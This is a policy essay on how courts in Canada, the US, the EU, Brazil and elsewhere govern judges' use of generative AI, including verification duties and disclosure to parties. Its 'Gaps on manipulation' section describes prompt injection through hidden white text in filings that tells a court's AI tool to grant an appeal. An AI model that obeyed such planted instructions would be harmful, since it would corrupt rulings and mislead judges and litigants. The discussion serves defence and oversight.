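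The Federal Court of Canada requires a party who files AI-generated content to declare it in the first paragraph. The court has committed not to use generative AI to decide cases or write judgments without public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Using AI In The Courtroom And Emerging Issues*. It allows AI to help with research.

American federal judges have only interim, non-binding guidance, which the courts' administrative office issued in July 2025. It cautions them against delegating decisions to AI, calls on them to verify AI output, and encourages each court to write its own policy. The guidance was already in circulation when Judges Neals and Wingate had to explain their faulty orders to the Senate.

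Proposed Rule 707, the formal rulemaking that has attracted the most attention, would not have changed this because it covers what parties put before the court, not what a judge asks a chatbot. It would hold machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert. An advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, but the committee above it sent the rule back for further study in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. At a hearing in October, experts struggled to say what distinguishes "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software.

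A separate idea was to add an AI certification to Rule 11, which already holds lawyers responsible for what they sign. Papers for an October committee meeting recommended against it because judges can already punish false filings, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were slowly moving toward shelving the wider AI project.

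Judges are treated differently from lawyers to protect judicial independence. Nobody should be able to punish a judge for how they reason, and a detailed code on working methods could become a way to put pressure on judges. Guidance can also influence judges without penalties. Eleven Canadian courts told Canadian Lawyer that the Judicial Council's guidelines shape how their judges approach generative AI. But a judge who adopts an invented citation usually risks only a reversal and some embarrassment, while a lawyer who files one risks a fine.

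### Gaps on manipulation

Several of the newer rules mention hidden instructions. Under the Quebec guidelines, judges should check the content, origin and format of parties' documents before passing them to an AI tool. The Canadian Judicial Council's second edition also covers prompt injection. The English guidance describes white text and concludes that it underscores the judge's personal responsibility. This response is weak because a judge cannot take responsibility for reading invisible words. Even under the Quebec rule, a judge without screening software would have to look for hidden text by hand.

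The EU's AI Act takes the more practical approach of making providers responsible. They must ensure that high-risk systems resist attempts by outsiders to alter their output by exploiting weaknesses, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes. A line hidden in white text that tells the model to grant the appeal seems to be such an input. From December 2027, a court could at least ask the provider how it had tested for this.

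Six weak arguments in ordinary black type would probably not qualify, since a party is entitled to make them. None of these rules requires a court to test how easily a better advocate can sway its AI assistant, although Suttle and Lillis have published a method for doing so.

Rodriguez found a possible example while testing an AI tool on a challenge to a Texas election law. The parties disagreed about which legal standard applied, and the tool, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adopted the plaintiffs' standard. *Judging AI* (2025) reports that Rodriguez suspected it did so simply because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. He had already published his ruling, which applied the same standard, so the experiment did no harm. A duty to verify the output would not have exposed the problem, because the answer was right and only the suspected reason for it was bad.

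### Should judges tell the parties?

If the judge in the builder's dispute had shown the parties the assistant's recommendation before ruling, the builder's lawyer would have seen at once that it did not account for the March 3 email. The simplest argument for disclosure is that parties cannot correct advice they do not know the judge has received.

The usual argument against requiring judges to disclose their use of AI is that they have never had to disclose similar help. The English guidance does not generally oblige judges to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. The Canadian Judicial Council compares AI tools to law clerks, translation software and spelling checkers, none of which a judge normally has to mention, according to Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*. The first edition of the Council's guidelines had already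 treated clerks and software alike by forbidding judges to delegate decisions "whether to a law clerk, administrative assistant, or computer program", as quoted in Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making*.

Confidentiality lets judges try out bad ideas in private, and they should have that freedom whether they use a clerk or a chatbot. If judges expected the parties to read every memo, they might stop asking clerks to argue the other side, and losing parties would search each discarded draft for grounds of appeal. The same would happen if the parties could read a judge's conversations with a chatbot.

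But an AI assistant differs from a clerk in ways that matter to the parties. A fault in a shared assistant can affect every case in the court, whereas a clerk's blind spot affects only one judge's cases. Parties can also rehearse their arguments on a commercial model, which they cannot do with a clerk. These differences are stronger reasons to disclose how the system works and how well it performs than to disclose what it told the judge in a particular case.

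The Canadian Judicial Council's position is roughly that an individual judge usually need not disclose any use of AI, but a court must be open about which tools it uses and how. The court should be ready to explain how it evaluated and secured them, what they do, and who oversees them. This seems the most workable position so far, provided that evaluation comes to include publishing error rates.

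Los Angeles falls well short of it. The court would not tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew about tests of the tool on their cases. Its policy, like Riverside's, requires disclosure only when AI has written an entire document. But judges in the Los Angeles pilot must edit every draft they adopt, so rulings that follow the pilot's rules should never be entirely AI-written, and the disclosure requirement will hardly ever apply.

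It also matters when a judge discloses using AI. In August 2026 a South African judge, Wentzel-Thompson, decided a dispute over car repayments after asking ChatGPT to match the borrower's payments to the bank's ledger. In the judgment, which Mawson quotes, the judge disclosed this and confirmed having checked the result. The disclosure lets the borrower check the figures, but the borrower had already lost and could challenge them only on appeal. If the judge had shown both sides the calculation before ruling, either could easily have corrected it.

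Courts are already supposed to let the parties respond to anything new that might affect the result, which covers part of the problem. Following this principle, the Quebec guidelines advise judges not to use AI to find outside information or analysis that could influence a decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it. If an assistant finds a precedent that neither side cited, the judge can put it to both sides without saying where it came from. Doing so would probably have exposed the invented authorities in the annulled Quebec arbitration award. It would not help with a summary that leaves out an email, because the judge would have nothing new to put to the parties.

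Disclosure can also help people who want to manipulate the system. A company that files a thousand similar claims would benefit from knowing which model and version the court uses. But secrecy is poor protection, since the suppliers of models for the Los Angeles tool are already publicly known. Secrecy also disadvantages a tenant with one case more than it does such a company.

Watermarks in AI-generated text may force courts to address their use of AI. According to Slaw, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text with a statistical pattern that software can detect. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. Anyone might soon be able to scan published judgments for such marks. A positive result could damage confidence in a court that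 had denied using AI, but it would not show whether the model had supplied the reasoning or only rephrased the judge's own sentences.

From December 2027, European law will require a court that uses a high-risk AI system to help decide a case about a person to inform that person. For certain decisions, the person can also ask for an explanation of the system's role. Courts will not have to give companies the same notice.

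Under Brazil's Resolution 615, judges need not disclose that they used generative AI to help write a ruling, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. If a party later discovered hidden white text in an opponent's filing, an appeal court could use this record to decide whether to look further. The court would also need the tool's inputs and answers to find out what the judge had seen, and Brazil's National Council of Justice recommends keeping these after an incident. The EU's AI Act will require courts to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but many appeals take longer.
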